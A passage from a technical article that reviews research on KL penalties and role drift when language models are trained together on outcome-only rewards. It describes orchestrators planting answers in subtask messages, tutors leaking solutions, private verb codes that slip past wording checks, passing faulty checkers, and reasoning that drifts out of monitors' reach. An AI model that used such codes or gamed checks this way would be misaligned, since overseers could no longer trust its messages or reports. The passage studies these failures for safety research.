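When the policy controlled every car in 10,000 new scenes, cars collided 6.4% of the time if it was trained with the penalty for diverging from the anchor and 8.9% of the time without it. When it controlled one car among others that replayed recorded human paths, collisions rose to 14.7% with the penalty and 27.3% without it. The two policies' reward curves looked similar during training, but without the penalty the divergence from the anchor kept growing. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed the difference.

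Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how much human driving data the anchor needs. They trained each policy on 20 billion steps of simulated driving, about 60 years' worth, and added a penalty of 1 for crashing or leaving the road. They computed the KL divergence in the same order as the 2024 study and gave it a weight of 0.075. The table shows results on 10,000 held-out scenes with recorded human traffic.

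| Human driving used for the anchor | Trips completed by the anchor alone | Trips completed after self-play | At-fault collisions after self-play | Off-road after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 24.2% | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 37.1% | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 53.8% | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 66.6% | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

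*Results in Cornelisse and colleagues.*

An anchor that completed only 37% of trips by itself cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. This is encouraging, because it means an anchor can pass on conventions without passing on its own poor driving. The anchored policies also left more distance to other cars and yielded at junctions. But they left the road about twice as often, and the 10-minute anchor lowered the share of completed trips. In the 200 hardest scenes, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. The recorded drivers could not react to the policy's car, so neither driving study measured cooperation with real people.

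A larger difference from these results is that a subtask message, unlike braking a car, has an effect only through its reader, and joint training changes the reader too. A comparable test for a delegating model would be to give its subtask messages to the original model, or to a person, and check whether accuracy holds.

### How the total spreads over a run

The KL divergence of a whole run is the sum of the divergences of its tokens, each calculated given the text before it. In a long delegation run of 10,000 tokens, an average of only 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats. All 10 could fall in a single 30-token subtask message, at a third of a nat per token, with no divergence in the other 9,970 tokens. A typical message from the trained model would then be around e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely under that model as under the reference model.

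If the penalty uses the sum and β is 0.1, 10 nats produce a penalty of 1, which is the entire reward on a pass-or-fail task. Raising the success rate from 40% to 80% would justify at most 4 nats over the whole run. But some recipes use the average. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for research on catalysts, divides the penalty by the length of the output. If a recipe does this without also dividing the reward term, the penalty for the same run is only 0.0001, and the model can reduce it further by writing more.

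In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested what a model does when its total divergence from the original model is limited to a fixed amount. They trained a policy on top of Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher in a 256-token conversation. The original Mixtral played the student, and the teacher received more reward when a second model rated the student's replies as positive. The researchers built the limit into the policy itself because a constant penalty either became too small to matter once the policy found a high-reward strategy or stopped it from learning.

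When its divergence from the original model was limited to 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half marks. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's transcript better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of pairs. Ten nats is also the furthest the best policy can diverge on a pass-or-fail task at β = 0.1, so these limits are not unusually loose.

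The teacher used most of its allowed divergence from the reference model in the first few turns. After that, staying silent added little divergence, because the reference model's predictions depend on the conversation so far, and a conversation full of silence makes more silence likely. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation but kept the same limit on total divergence, the average per token fell, but empty replies were as common as before with a limit of 10 nats and more common with a limit of 20. They advise developers to monitor the total instead of the average.

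An orchestrator could develop a private shorthand in the same way. If its first two subtask messages used an odd abbreviation, the reference model would assign the abbreviation a high probability in the third, so using it again would add little to the penalty. A worker with a fresh context would not have the earlier messages, so it would have to work out the shorthand from scratch each time.

A developer can respond by limiting each message separately. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this for teams of models that take turns writing in a shared conversation. It adds up the token divergences of each agent's messages and raises the penalty when the average per message approaches a limit. But it measures divergence from the policy just before each update, so the limit, like clipping, does not tie the model's messages to their original meaning.

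Such a limit has to cover the messages as well as the replies to them. In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026), a fixed limit kept the divergence of a model's responses almost flat, but the probabilities it assigned to the prompts kept drifting. A subtask message is the worker's prompt, so a penalty on workers' replies alone could let the messages drift.

Separate limits also block new strategies. A limit of 1 nat per message would stop the orchestrator from always writing a better request that the reference model writes once in 1,000 attempts, because that takes 6.9 nats. To allow the new request and still protect the wording, the limit would have to apply only to how the orchestrator phrases a given request. That requires a way to recognise when two messages ask for the same thing.

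### A private convention that costs little

A KL penalty works well when several conventions earn the same reward, as with the scrambled vocabulary earlier. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a game with a question about where Barack Obama was born. One player is told to signal either "correct" or "incorrect" by naming a city. The other player sees only the city and guesses which signal was meant. Both score 1 if the guess is right. Using "Nairobi" for correct and "Honolulu" for incorrect earns the same full score as the truthful convention.

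Jacob and colleagues penalised both players for moving away from a language model's answers. If the model, asked for a correct answer, names Honolulu 90% of the time and Nairobi 10%, the first player's penalty is 0.11 nats for always naming Honolulu and 2.3 nats for always naming Nairobi, so the penalty favours the truthful convention. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) uses the same idea to let a person choose the convention with an instruction such as "Select the same number as Alice".

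The penalty is much weaker where the reference model gives several wordings equal probability. Suppose the worker's reply counts as the final answer, and the orchestrator can pick the right year out of four but the worker can only guess. The reference model might begin the request to the worker with "find", "look up", "identify" or "determine" the release year, each a quarter of the time. If the orchestrator and worker train together, they can learn a code in which each verb stands for one year.

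Given the right year, the orchestrator now uses one verb every time instead of a quarter of the time, which adds a divergence of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The worker gives one year every time instead of a quarter of the time, which adds the same amount. At β = 0.1, the total of 2.77 nats lowers the reward by about 0.28, while the rise in accuracy from 25% to 100% increases it by 0.75. The penalty would outweigh the gain from the full convention only if β were above 0.27.

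Every message would still be plain English. If the four years were equally common, each verb would appear as often as before, so counting wordings would not reveal the code. We would have to compare the verbs with the answers to find it.

A small accidental match is enough to start training toward such a convention, even though neither instance gains by changing alone. Suppose the orchestrator uses the "right" verb 35% of the time and the worker responds to it with the "right" year 35% of the time. Accuracy is then 26.3% instead of 25%, a gain of 0.013, and the penalty for both instances is 0.005. In this example, the gain from small matches like this exceeds the penalty whenever β is below 0.25, so training would tend to strengthen them.

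An orchestrator that knew the answer could also write it in the message, as in the sub-questions that Cao and colleagues found. This needs no shared code with the worker, but it may reduce the reward more. If the reference model puts the answer in a subtask message once in 1,000 attempts, doing so every time reduces the reward by 0.69 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.28 for the code.

The penalty does limit how much a code can carry. For a code over n equally likely answers, the penalty is 2β ln n, and the code can raise accuracy by at most 1 − 1/n. At β = 0.1, the penalty exceeds the gain beyond about 140 alternatives, even if the orchestrator had that many equally natural phrasings to choose from. At β = 0.01, the limit is about 5 × 10²¹ alternatives. A competent worker also removes most of the gain. If it finds the right year by itself 90% of the time, the full convention incurs a penalty of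 0.15 and raises accuracy by only 0.10.

Freezing the worker changes the result much more. A frozen worker that treats the four verbs alike guesses right a quarter of the time whichever verb it reads, so the orchestrator gains nothing from the code at any value of β, and at β = 0.1 it still incurs a penalty of 0.14 for using it. This protection depends on the worker treating the verbs alike. If the worker already leans towards 1962 when it reads "identify", the orchestrator can learn to exploit that tendency, though it cannot give the worker a new one.

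Developers who want the worker to improve could also anchor it more tightly than they anchor the orchestrator. Bakhtin and colleagues' Diplomacy agent similarly assumed that other players stayed closer to the anchor than it did. They also trained an agent entirely against frozen imitators of people. It scored an average of 23% against human players, a few points below the anchored agents, but the difference was within the margin of error.

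*Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models* (Turkcan, 2026) trains the writer and the reader together under a penalty of this size, with β at 0.1 and the untrained model as the frozen reference. Several copies of a small model attempt the same maths problem. The most confident copy then writes a hint, and the less confident ones revise their answers after reading it. One set of added parameters is used for both writing and revising. With 32 copies, training raised accuracy over untrained hints and revisions from 68.0% to 70.5% for one model, from 45.0% to 46.3% for a second and from 66.0% to 72.2% for a third.

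A private code would also raise accuracy, so these gains do not show whether the hints kept their ordinary meaning. There is some reason to think they did, since the prompt asks for the final answer in the hint, which leaves little for a code to add, and training lasted only 60 steps. Giving the trained hints to the untrained model would settle the question.

### Close to the imitator but far from the people

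A pretrained model is a learned imitation of human writing, so staying close to it does not guarantee staying close to how people write. Cohen and colleagues show this with KL divergence. Suppose people never use a certain code in their instructions, but the pretrained model, because of its uncertainty about this, uses it 1% of the time. If the model still uses the code 1% of the time after reinforcement learning, its divergence from the pretrained model is zero. People's divergence from the pretrained model is only 0.01 nats, but the trained model's divergence from people is infinite because people never use the code. Sullivan and Koller avoid this problem by measuring drift from human language itself.

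Cohen and colleagues also prove a stronger result about an ideal imitator. This imitator assigns some weight to every rule that a computer program could express, and more weight to rules with shorter programs. One such rule is that a person behaves normally until some new event occurs and then single-mindedly pursues a particular goal. If the event has never happened, nothing in the imitator's data counts against this rule.

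If a rule departs from the normal one only after a new event, its weight relative to the normal rule depends only on the length of the program needed to state the extra part. If the extra part takes 30 bits, the imitator gives the rule at least 2⁻³⁰ of the normal rule's weight, and a policy that follows it after the event has a total divergence of at most about 21 nats for the rest of its existence. By the theorem, for any goal and any new event, some policy achieves nearly the best possible result within a limit of this kind. More training data barely raises the limit, because it takes a very long time to run out of simple events that have never happened.

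The theorem assumes an ideal imitator, an event that has never happened before, and a divergence summed over the agent's whole future. The reward can be any function with values between 0 and 1, including pass-or-fail rewards. Real language models are not ideal imitators. The silent teacher experiment suggests that part of the argument still applies to them, because Mixtral also gave simple, unhelpful behaviour enough probability for training to amplify. But the experiment did not test the claim that the policies with the highest reward are themselves simple.

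This gap could plausibly matter in delegation. People have written many instructions to colleagues but few to fresh copies of themselves that will forget everything afterwards, so the reference model has to extrapolate. It may give a probability of one in 10,000 to an odd style of subtask message that people would never use. Training could then make that style routine with a KL divergence of about 9.2 nats from the reference model.

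An optimist can reply that the theorem proves such policies exist, not that training will find them, and that an odd style must still raise reward enough to offset its penalty. For subtasks to be readable, people also only need to understand a message, not be likely to write it themselves. So the gap between the imitator and the people it imitates does less harm here than it would if the aim were to rule out dangerous actions.

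Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of human behaviour that remains plausible. If the true model is among them, a limit on divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people it imitates. When the plausible models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. No one has found a practical way to build such an imitator for a large language model.

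### Rewards with extreme errors

A policy can also earn a high reward at low KL divergence without bringing any real benefit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed rewards, where the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the chance that the reference model earns a reward above t is 1/t³ when t is large. A policy that earns more than 1,000 once in every 1,000 attempts raises its average reward by about 1, with a divergence from the reference model of roughly 0.013 nats. A policy that earns more than a million once in a million attempts raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. Average reward can therefore rise by any amount while the divergence approaches zero, and if the extreme rewards are scoring errors, none of that rise is a real improvement.

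The theorem requires a heavy-tailed reward with a finite average under the reference model. The version for language models also assumes that each token only extends the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. A run that includes web searches does not strictly satisfy the assumption about tokens.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which imitate human ratings, and found their scores more consistent with light tails than with heavy ones. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but a policy that wrote the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward at a divergence of 13 nats.

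The theorem cannot apply to a pass-or-fail reward, because a reward between 0 and 1 has no extreme values. The average of such a reward can change by at most √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.01 nats can raise the success rate by at most 7 percentage points. The theorem can still apply to rewards without a ceiling, such as a trading agent's profit. Capping those rewards would prevent this, but the agent would then have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the caps.

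Kwa and colleagues also prove, more reassuringly, that making the penalty weaker and weaker eventually produces unlimited real benefit. But this result requires light tails, scoring errors that are independent of real quality, a continuous reward and no upper limit on real benefit. A pass-or-fail reward fails the last two conditions, so neither this result nor their warning applies to it.

With a pass-or-fail reward, the best policy under the penalty scales up the reference model's false passes as much as its genuine ones, so the same share of its passes are false. Suppose the reference model solves a task once in a million attempts but passes the checker without solving it once in 1,000. At β = 0.1, the best policy passes about 96% of the time, and 999 of every 1,000 passes are false.

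In the film example, a badly written checker might accept any reply that contains "1962". A worker that listed every year from 1950 to 1970 would then pass, and training would teach the orchestrator to ask for such lists. The orchestrator could write those requests in ordinary English, and the workers would understand them as a person would.

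## Decomposers that take over the solver's job

Outcome-only training can go wrong even with a perfect checker, because the checker scores only the final answer, regardless of which model worked it out. An orchestrator can earn the reward by doing the worker's job and passing the result in the subtask message. In July 2026, Cao and colleagues at MIT and Harvard measured how often this happens in two small systems.

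### Two systems and two probes

In the first system, a 7-billion-parameter decomposer reads a question and some supporting passages, then writes two to four sub-questions. A half-billion-parameter solver answers them in order and returns the final answer. The questions come from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each question requires combining several facts. The decomposer's prompt requires it to refer to earlier answers by number. In the prompt's example, about the country that contains Mount Everest, the decomposer may write "What is the population of #1?" but not "What is the population of Nepal?", because finding Nepal is the solver's job. The researchers chose a very weak solver partly because developers often pair a strong planner with cheap workers and partly to increase the pressure towards drift.

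The second system answers yes/no questions from HotpotQA, a dataset based on Wikipedia. One 3-billion-parameter model writes a search query, a frozen keyword search finds a passage, and another 3-billion-parameter model, the reader, answers from the question and the passage. The reader's prompt tells it to rely on the passage and to say so if the passage doesn't support an answer.

Training rewarded only the final answer and included no KL penalty. The paper is unclear about whether training also updated the solver, but this matters little here because a solver can copy a name out of a question without learning a new convention.

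The researchers tested each system for role drift in a different way. For the decomposer, they counted the sub-questions that contained an entity from the correct answer. For the reader, they swapped in a passage that implied the opposite answer. For example, when asked whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state, a reader that relies on the passage should switch from yes to no if the new passage puts Mount Diablo in Nevada.

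| | Before reinforcement learning | After outcome-only training | After training with Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposer system: accuracy | 24.0% | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Decomposer: sub-questions containing an answer | 14% | 59.6% | 14.3% |
| Reader system: accuracy | – | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| Reader: follows the changed passage | 86% | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Reader: correct despite an unrelated passage | – | 18.7% | 3.0% |

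*Results in Cao and colleagues; the last two columns average three runs.*

The rate of planted answers rose suddenly, tripling within a single pass after the fourth of ten passes through the training data. It rose by a factor of two to five in every run. The reader drifted gradually. A reader that ignored the passage would have scored 50.6% on the swap test.

The remedy, Role Anchor, kept both probes near their starting levels, but the decomposer system gained only 5.7 points of accuracy with it, compared with 31.0 without it. Cao and colleagues conclude that 86% of the apparent gain came from the decomposer leaving its role. That figure is an average over three runs and varies by 19 points between them. Calculating it from the average gains instead gives 82%. The test set had only 200 questions.

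The reader's accuracy is harder to interpret. Always giving the more common answer to a yes/no question scores at least 50%, but both trained readers scored lower. They presumably lost points by declining to answer when the passage didn't support an answer, as the prompt allows. If so, part of what the unanchored reader learned was to guess more often, which would also explain its better score with unrelated passages.

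### How Role Anchor works

Role Anchor compares a model's predictions under two prompts. The role prompt contains the rules about the model's job, and the neutral prompt leaves them out. For each candidate next token v, the score

u(v) = ln p(v | role prompt) − ln p(v | neutral prompt)

measures how much the role prompt raises or lowers the token's probability. The method then subtracts the average score over the candidates, which are the model's five most likely tokens. This step is called centring. The penalty is the squared difference between the trained model's centred scores and those of a frozen reference model, averaged over candidates and positions. Training subtracts λ times this penalty from the reward.

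Suppose the decomposer has written "What is the population of" and can continue only with "#1" or "Nepal". Before reinforcement learning, it writes "#1" 80% of the time under the role prompt and 50% under the neutral one. The scores are 0.47 for "#1" and −0.92 for "Nepal", and centring turns them into 0.69 and −0.69. If training makes the model write "Nepal" 90% of the time under both prompts, the role prompt no longer affects the choice, so both scores are zero and the penalty is 0.69², or 0.48.

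Training might instead multiply the odds of "Nepal" over "#1" by the same factor under both prompts. If the model now writes "#1" 50% of the time under the role prompt and 20% under the neutral one, the raw scores become 0.92 and −0.47, both 0.45 higher than before. Centring removes this shared shift, so the penalty is zero.

Cao and colleagues intend this, because a shift shared by all tokens doesn't change how the role prompt reweights them, and penalising it would hold back ordinary learning. But in the example the model now plants "Nepal" half the time instead of a fifth of the time, and Role Anchor doesn't penalise the change. A plain KL penalty would measure it as 0.22 nats, because it compares the model's behaviour with the reference model's. Role Anchor preserves the difference the role prompt makes, and that difference can stay the same while behaviour under the role prompt gets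 worse.

The decomposer did not exploit this gap in the experiments, and the rate of planted answers stayed at about 14%. There was also only a modest effect for training to preserve, since the role prompt lowered that rate from 21% to 13% in the untrained model.

The researchers argue that Role Anchor redirects learning instead of suppressing it. They found that the decomposer's successive parameter updates pointed in a fairly consistent direction without the anchor (an average cosine similarity of 0.36) and in almost unrelated directions with it (0.07). However, an anchor that mostly stopped the decomposer from learning would produce the same pattern, and the anchored decomposer did learn little. The argument is stronger for the reader, whose updates stayed more consistent under the anchor (0.20, compared with 0.32 without it).

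In a separate set of runs, the researchers varied the anchor's strength. A weak anchor (λ = 0.02) raised the reader's accuracy from 34% to 41% and how often it followed changed passages from 75% to 90%. They suggest that the passages were more reliable than the model's memory, so mildly enforcing the reader's role helped. But the unanchored reader averaged 44.7% over three runs in the main experiment, far above the 34% it scored here and also above the weakly anchored reader's 41%. The seven-point gain is promising, but it amounts to only about 12 of the 176 test questions and needs more runs to confirm.

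### Whether a plain KL penalty would have been enough

The study has no condition with an ordinary KL penalty, the most important comparison for testing the optimistic argument, but a rough calculation can estimate the penalty's effect. Planted answers rose from 14% of sub-questions to 59.6%. Counting only the choice to plant an answer or not, that is a divergence of 0.56 nats per sub-question, or about 1.7 nats for a list of three. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.17, less than the 0.25 gain in accuracy over the anchored system, so planting answers would still have been worthwhile. The penalty would have cancelled the gain only with β above about 0.15, and many recent recipes use a hundredth of that or less. The penalty is small because the starting model already planted answers in one sub-question out of seven, against its instructions.

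In a related experiment, *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did use a KL penalty, with β at 0.05, while training a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions so that frozen solvers would answer them more accurately. The training also subtracted 1 from the reward if a rewrite made the correct answer more than five times as predictable to a separate model. Without this leak penalty, accuracy on held-out questions rose quickly and then declined, which the paper attributes to the rewriter giving away answers.

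The final results were better with the leak penalty. On one set of school maths problems, the smallest solver scored 45.3% on the original questions, 59.4% on rewrites from a rewriter trained without the leak penalty and 61.6% on rewrites from one trained with it. So the KL penalty did not prevent leaking, but most of the gain did not depend on leaking. Planted answers are also less useful to a solver stronger than the rewriter, and Zhou and colleagues tested solvers of up to 72 billion parameters.

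### Tutors that give away the solution

A much weaker solver may exaggerate both the drift and the downside of preventing it. A tutoring experiment helps separate the two. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor on conversations with a frozen student model of 8 billion parameters. The reward was the student's success on a maths problem after the conversation, minus a penalty λ if judge models found that the tutor had given away the solution or been unhelpful in other ways.

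| Tutor | Conversations that give away the solution | Rise in the student's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 11.3 points |
| λ = 0 | 89.5% | 36.2 points |
| λ = 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 points |
| λ = 0.75 | 10.6% | 25.3 points |
| λ = 1.0 | 18.4% | 24.7 points |
| λ = 1.25 | 15.1% | 29.1 points |
| λ = 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 points |

*Results in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues.*

With no penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in nine out of ten conversations, even though the student was slightly larger than the tutor, so role drift does not require a very weak solver. At λ = 0.5, the tutor leaked the solution less often than before training and still kept 79% of the improvement from unrestricted training, whereas the anchored decomposer kept only about 18%. Cao and colleagues give a likely reason for their result: a half-billion-parameter solver leaves a decomposer few ways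 to improve the answers without solving the problem itself. A capable worker can make good use of a better subtask, so holding the orchestrator to its role loses less of the improvement from training.

### Workers that stop contributing

Joint training can also leave the worker with little influence. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a system in which one agent plans and another reasons through the steps, both using the same model with different prompts. The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to that agent's message and recording how much the predictions for the next message changed. Both agents mattered before training, but the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero during training.

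In one example, the system had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent replied with a blank message, then copied 2,520 as the final answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2! · 2!) = 1,260, and a reasoning agent that worked through the problem might have caught the mistake.

Here the drift did not improve accuracy, which was 75.0% on a standard set of maths problems before training and 74.4% after. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drift partly to the training algorithm, which divides the learning signal from each attempt by its number of turns. If two attempts earn the same reward but one takes two turns and the other four, each turn of the shorter attempt counts twice as much. Blank replies end conversations sooner, so training favours them. The training objective's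 KL penalty towards a reference model did not prevent this.

Removing the division helped but did not fully solve the problem. The researchers also rewarded messages that influenced later steps and trained the reasoning agent to restart when its earlier work had misled it. With all these changes, average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose from 52.0% to 58.4%. A single agent with ordinary training scored 55.1%, which was better than the drifting team but worse than the team with all the changes.

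A solver can also come to depend on its decomposer. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reasoning model trained on questions that came with sub-questions from a separate decomposer. The sub-questions helped at first, but the model came to rely on them too heavily and stopped improving.

Planner and executor roles can stay distinct during training. In *PilotRL* (2025), one 8-billion-parameter model learned to act as both planner and executor, and the executor's adherence to the plan improved early in training and then stayed stable. But the training scored the planner, the executor, and the final result separately, so this is not evidence that roles stay distinct when only the final result is scored.

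Sharing one model between the roles has had mixed results. It did not stop the decomposer from taking over the solver's job in Zhang and colleagues' reasoning agent. But in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), where three roles cooperate to turn a planning problem into a formal specification, a shared model trained more stably than separate ones.

Ordinary performance measures would miss most of this. *Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator with frozen workers and a KL penalty of 0.001, and compared it with 22 other systems on accuracy, cost and context length. An orchestrator that planted answers could do well on all three. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scores the plan itself, but its completeness reward checks only that the plan has the right format and runs, so a plan full of planted answers would pass.

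### Wrong job or lost meaning

A planted answer is usually a clear message. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, the question is which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The decomposer wrote three sub-questions, asking first for the location of Imperial, a place in Texas, second for counties near Pecos County, and third which other county borders Pecos County.

The answer is Crockett County. The decomposer found the intermediate answer, Pecos County, in the passages and left the last step to the solver. The probe counts this as drift, but the solver still has some work to do, so a planted entity does not always give away the final answer. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), another study of tutoring, sets the limit at giving the solution or making the remaining work trivial. By that standard, the third sub-question might be acceptable.

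These messages meet the earlier definition of shared meaning, because the decomposer, the solver and a human reader would all interpret the third sub-question in the same way. If the worker starts with a fresh context, naming the county is even better than referring to "#1". It also lets the solver answer the third sub-question without waiting for the first, whereas a chain of numbered references has to run in order. This weakens the researchers' argument that planting answers prevents parallel work.

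The decomposer wrote all three questions before the solver answered any of them. If the solver had replied "Reeves County" to the first, the third would still have asked about Pecos County. But someone reading the exchange would assume that the solver located Imperial and that the later questions built on its reply. A person checking the work step by step would therefore be checking a step that had no effect, and would not see the decomposer's own reading of the passages, which is the step that mattered.

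A message can also do the wrong job by changing the task, which is more damaging. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, systems trained only on whether the solver found a plan often weakened the goal in the specification. The solver then correctly solved an easier problem than the one the user had set. The specification is readable, and a person could find the fault by comparing it with the original request. The same comparison would reveal planted answers, so readable messages still help in both cases if someone checks more than whether the wording is clear.

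Training against a worker can also make the messages inaccurate. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, trained a decomposer to help a second model, the synthesizer, write short programs. The task might be to turn [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. The decomposer names an intermediate list as a subgoal, such as [7, −1, 2, −2, −1], and the synthesizer writes one line of code to produce it, here subtracting 2 from every element. The researchers froze the synthesizer and rewarded the decomposer for subgoals that made the synthesizer likely to write the correct line.

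After this training, the decomposer's subgoals matched the correct intermediate lists in only 31.7% of steps, compared with 79.2% for a decomposer trained only to imitate them. Yet the synthesizer wrote exactly the correct line in 87.2% of steps, up from 73.0%. In at least 55% of steps, the synthesizer received a request for one list and wrote code that produces another. The subgoals now prompted the right code without accurately describing what it should do. Because the synthesizer was frozen, it had not learned new meanings for the subgoals. The decomposer had found inputs to which the synthesizer already responded well.

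As a result, the system solved 73.6% of tasks, compared with 66.5%. These were small models trained from scratch, and their subgoals were lists of numbers, so the inaccuracy may not carry over to subgoals written in English. Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained model, also solved more tasks, but the gain was small. It solved 69 of 200, compared with 61 after imitation training alone.

Zenkner and colleagues also kept a term rewarding imitation of the correct subgoals throughout training. Up to a constant, this term is a KL divergence with the correct subgoals first and the model second, the order Sullivan and Koller use to measure drift. Without it, the subgoals matched the correct lists in only 2% to 9% of training steps, and the system solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks. With the term, the system worked well, but most of the subgoals were still wrong if taken literally.

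## How heavy reinforcement learning changes a model's language

The decomposers that planted answers still wrote ordinary English, though they misused it. A stronger objection to the optimistic argument is that heavy reinforcement learning changes the language itself. There is evidence for this, but most of it concerns text that a model writes for its own use, whereas a subtask message has another reader.

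### Early cases

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, studied drift in a two-player game. A speaker described one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener had to pick the right one, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly at random. The speaker started as a small captioning model trained on human descriptions. Both players then received a reward when the listener picked correctly, and in the main experiments they learned together.

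| Speaker | Accuracy with the listener trained alongside it | Accuracy with human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model trained on reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Trained on reward from scratch | 98% | 50% |

*Results on the harder pairs of scenes in Lazaridou and colleagues.*

Reward raised accuracy with the speaker's partner but lowered it with people. Without the penalty, the speaker began producing ungrammatical strings such as "it is camping camping". With the penalty, the speaker wrote mostly grammatical sentences, but people still understood it less well than the original captioning model.

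Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. In semantic drift, a word comes to mean the wrong thing, as when one speaker wrote "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, a sentence stays fluent and true, but the trained listener infers more from it than a person would.

One experiment isolated pragmatic drift by limiting the speaker to captions that people had written for the target scene. When training changed only the speaker's choice of caption, the trained listener was right 88% of the time and people 92%. When training also changed how both players processed the images, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, and the trained listener still picked the right one. This kind of code incurs almost no KL penalty on wording,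 although the drop in people's accuracy was small.

When the penalised speaker trained against a frozen listener that had learned from human captions, its accuracy with people was 75%, compared with 69% when the listener kept training.

In 2025, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a much larger model, by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, without first showing it worked examples. As Sullivan and Koller recount, its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made the text more readable but lowered performance. This is the best-known sign that readability reduces performance, but it is little evidence that the language lost meaning. Sullivan and Koller doubt whether the mixing counts as drift at all, because bilingual people also mix languages. A worker that knows both languages could easily read such a message.

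### Reasoning that people cannot read

Jose (2025) found that frontier reasoning models sometimes write passages that look like nonsense in the middle of otherwise sensible reasoning. Sullivan and Koller report that removing these passages lowered accuracy considerably, and they infer that the models can use text that people cannot follow.

That inference may be right, but cutting a passage also leaves a kind of gap that did not occur in training. It removes tokens too, and a model can use extra tokens for internal computation whatever words they contain. Replacing each passage with unrelated text of the same length would help separate these explanations.

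METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published excerpts from the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. In one, fragments such as "Ear illusions" appear between ordinary notes about the next coding step. METR described such passages as occasional.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, from coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning that the model needed. In one large set of tests, OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor and that longer reasoning made monitoring easier. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning contained less of the information that would reveal misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. This decline is weak evidence of language drift, because a model can leave out incriminating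 details and still write clear English. The card also tracks how often Astra reasons about how it will be graded, which evaluators could measure only because they could read those passages.

The text that models write for users has also changed, but more mildly. Sullivan and Koller describe online tools that translate the habitual style of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English. One turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge." Another model would probably understand the first version, and a person would on a second reading. Subtask messages seem more likely to change in this way than to break into fragments like those in the GPT-5 excerpt.

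### What Sullivan and Koller prove

In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller turned the informal warning from Korbak and colleagues about outcome-only training into theorems. They define the drift of a model π as

drift(π) = average over prompts x of KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) )

where z is the reasoning, y is the final answer and P is the distribution of what people would write. Nobody can compute P, but the proofs need only a few assumptions, mainly that every possible text has some probability, however small, and that texts have a maximum length.

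The first theorem concerns training on final answers alone. Its proof mixes two policies: the starting model, and one that always gives the right answer after whatever reasoning people would be least likely to write. If the mixture follows the starting model once in 1,000 times, its reward is at least as high as the starting model's, but almost every text that a person might write becomes a thousand times less likely, which adds about 6.9 nats of drift. Following the starting model once in a million times adds 13.8 nats, and the drift grows without limit as the mixture follows the starting model less often.

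In the theorem, a training run is any sequence of models whose reward never falls, whether or not an actual training algorithm would produce it.

The second theorem shows that supervised training on a fixed set of examples keeps the model's predictions from moving further from those examples than they were at the start. Because the examples are a finite distance from human language, the model's drift is bounded. The bound may be high, and Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular supervised run could drift more than a particular reinforcement learning run.

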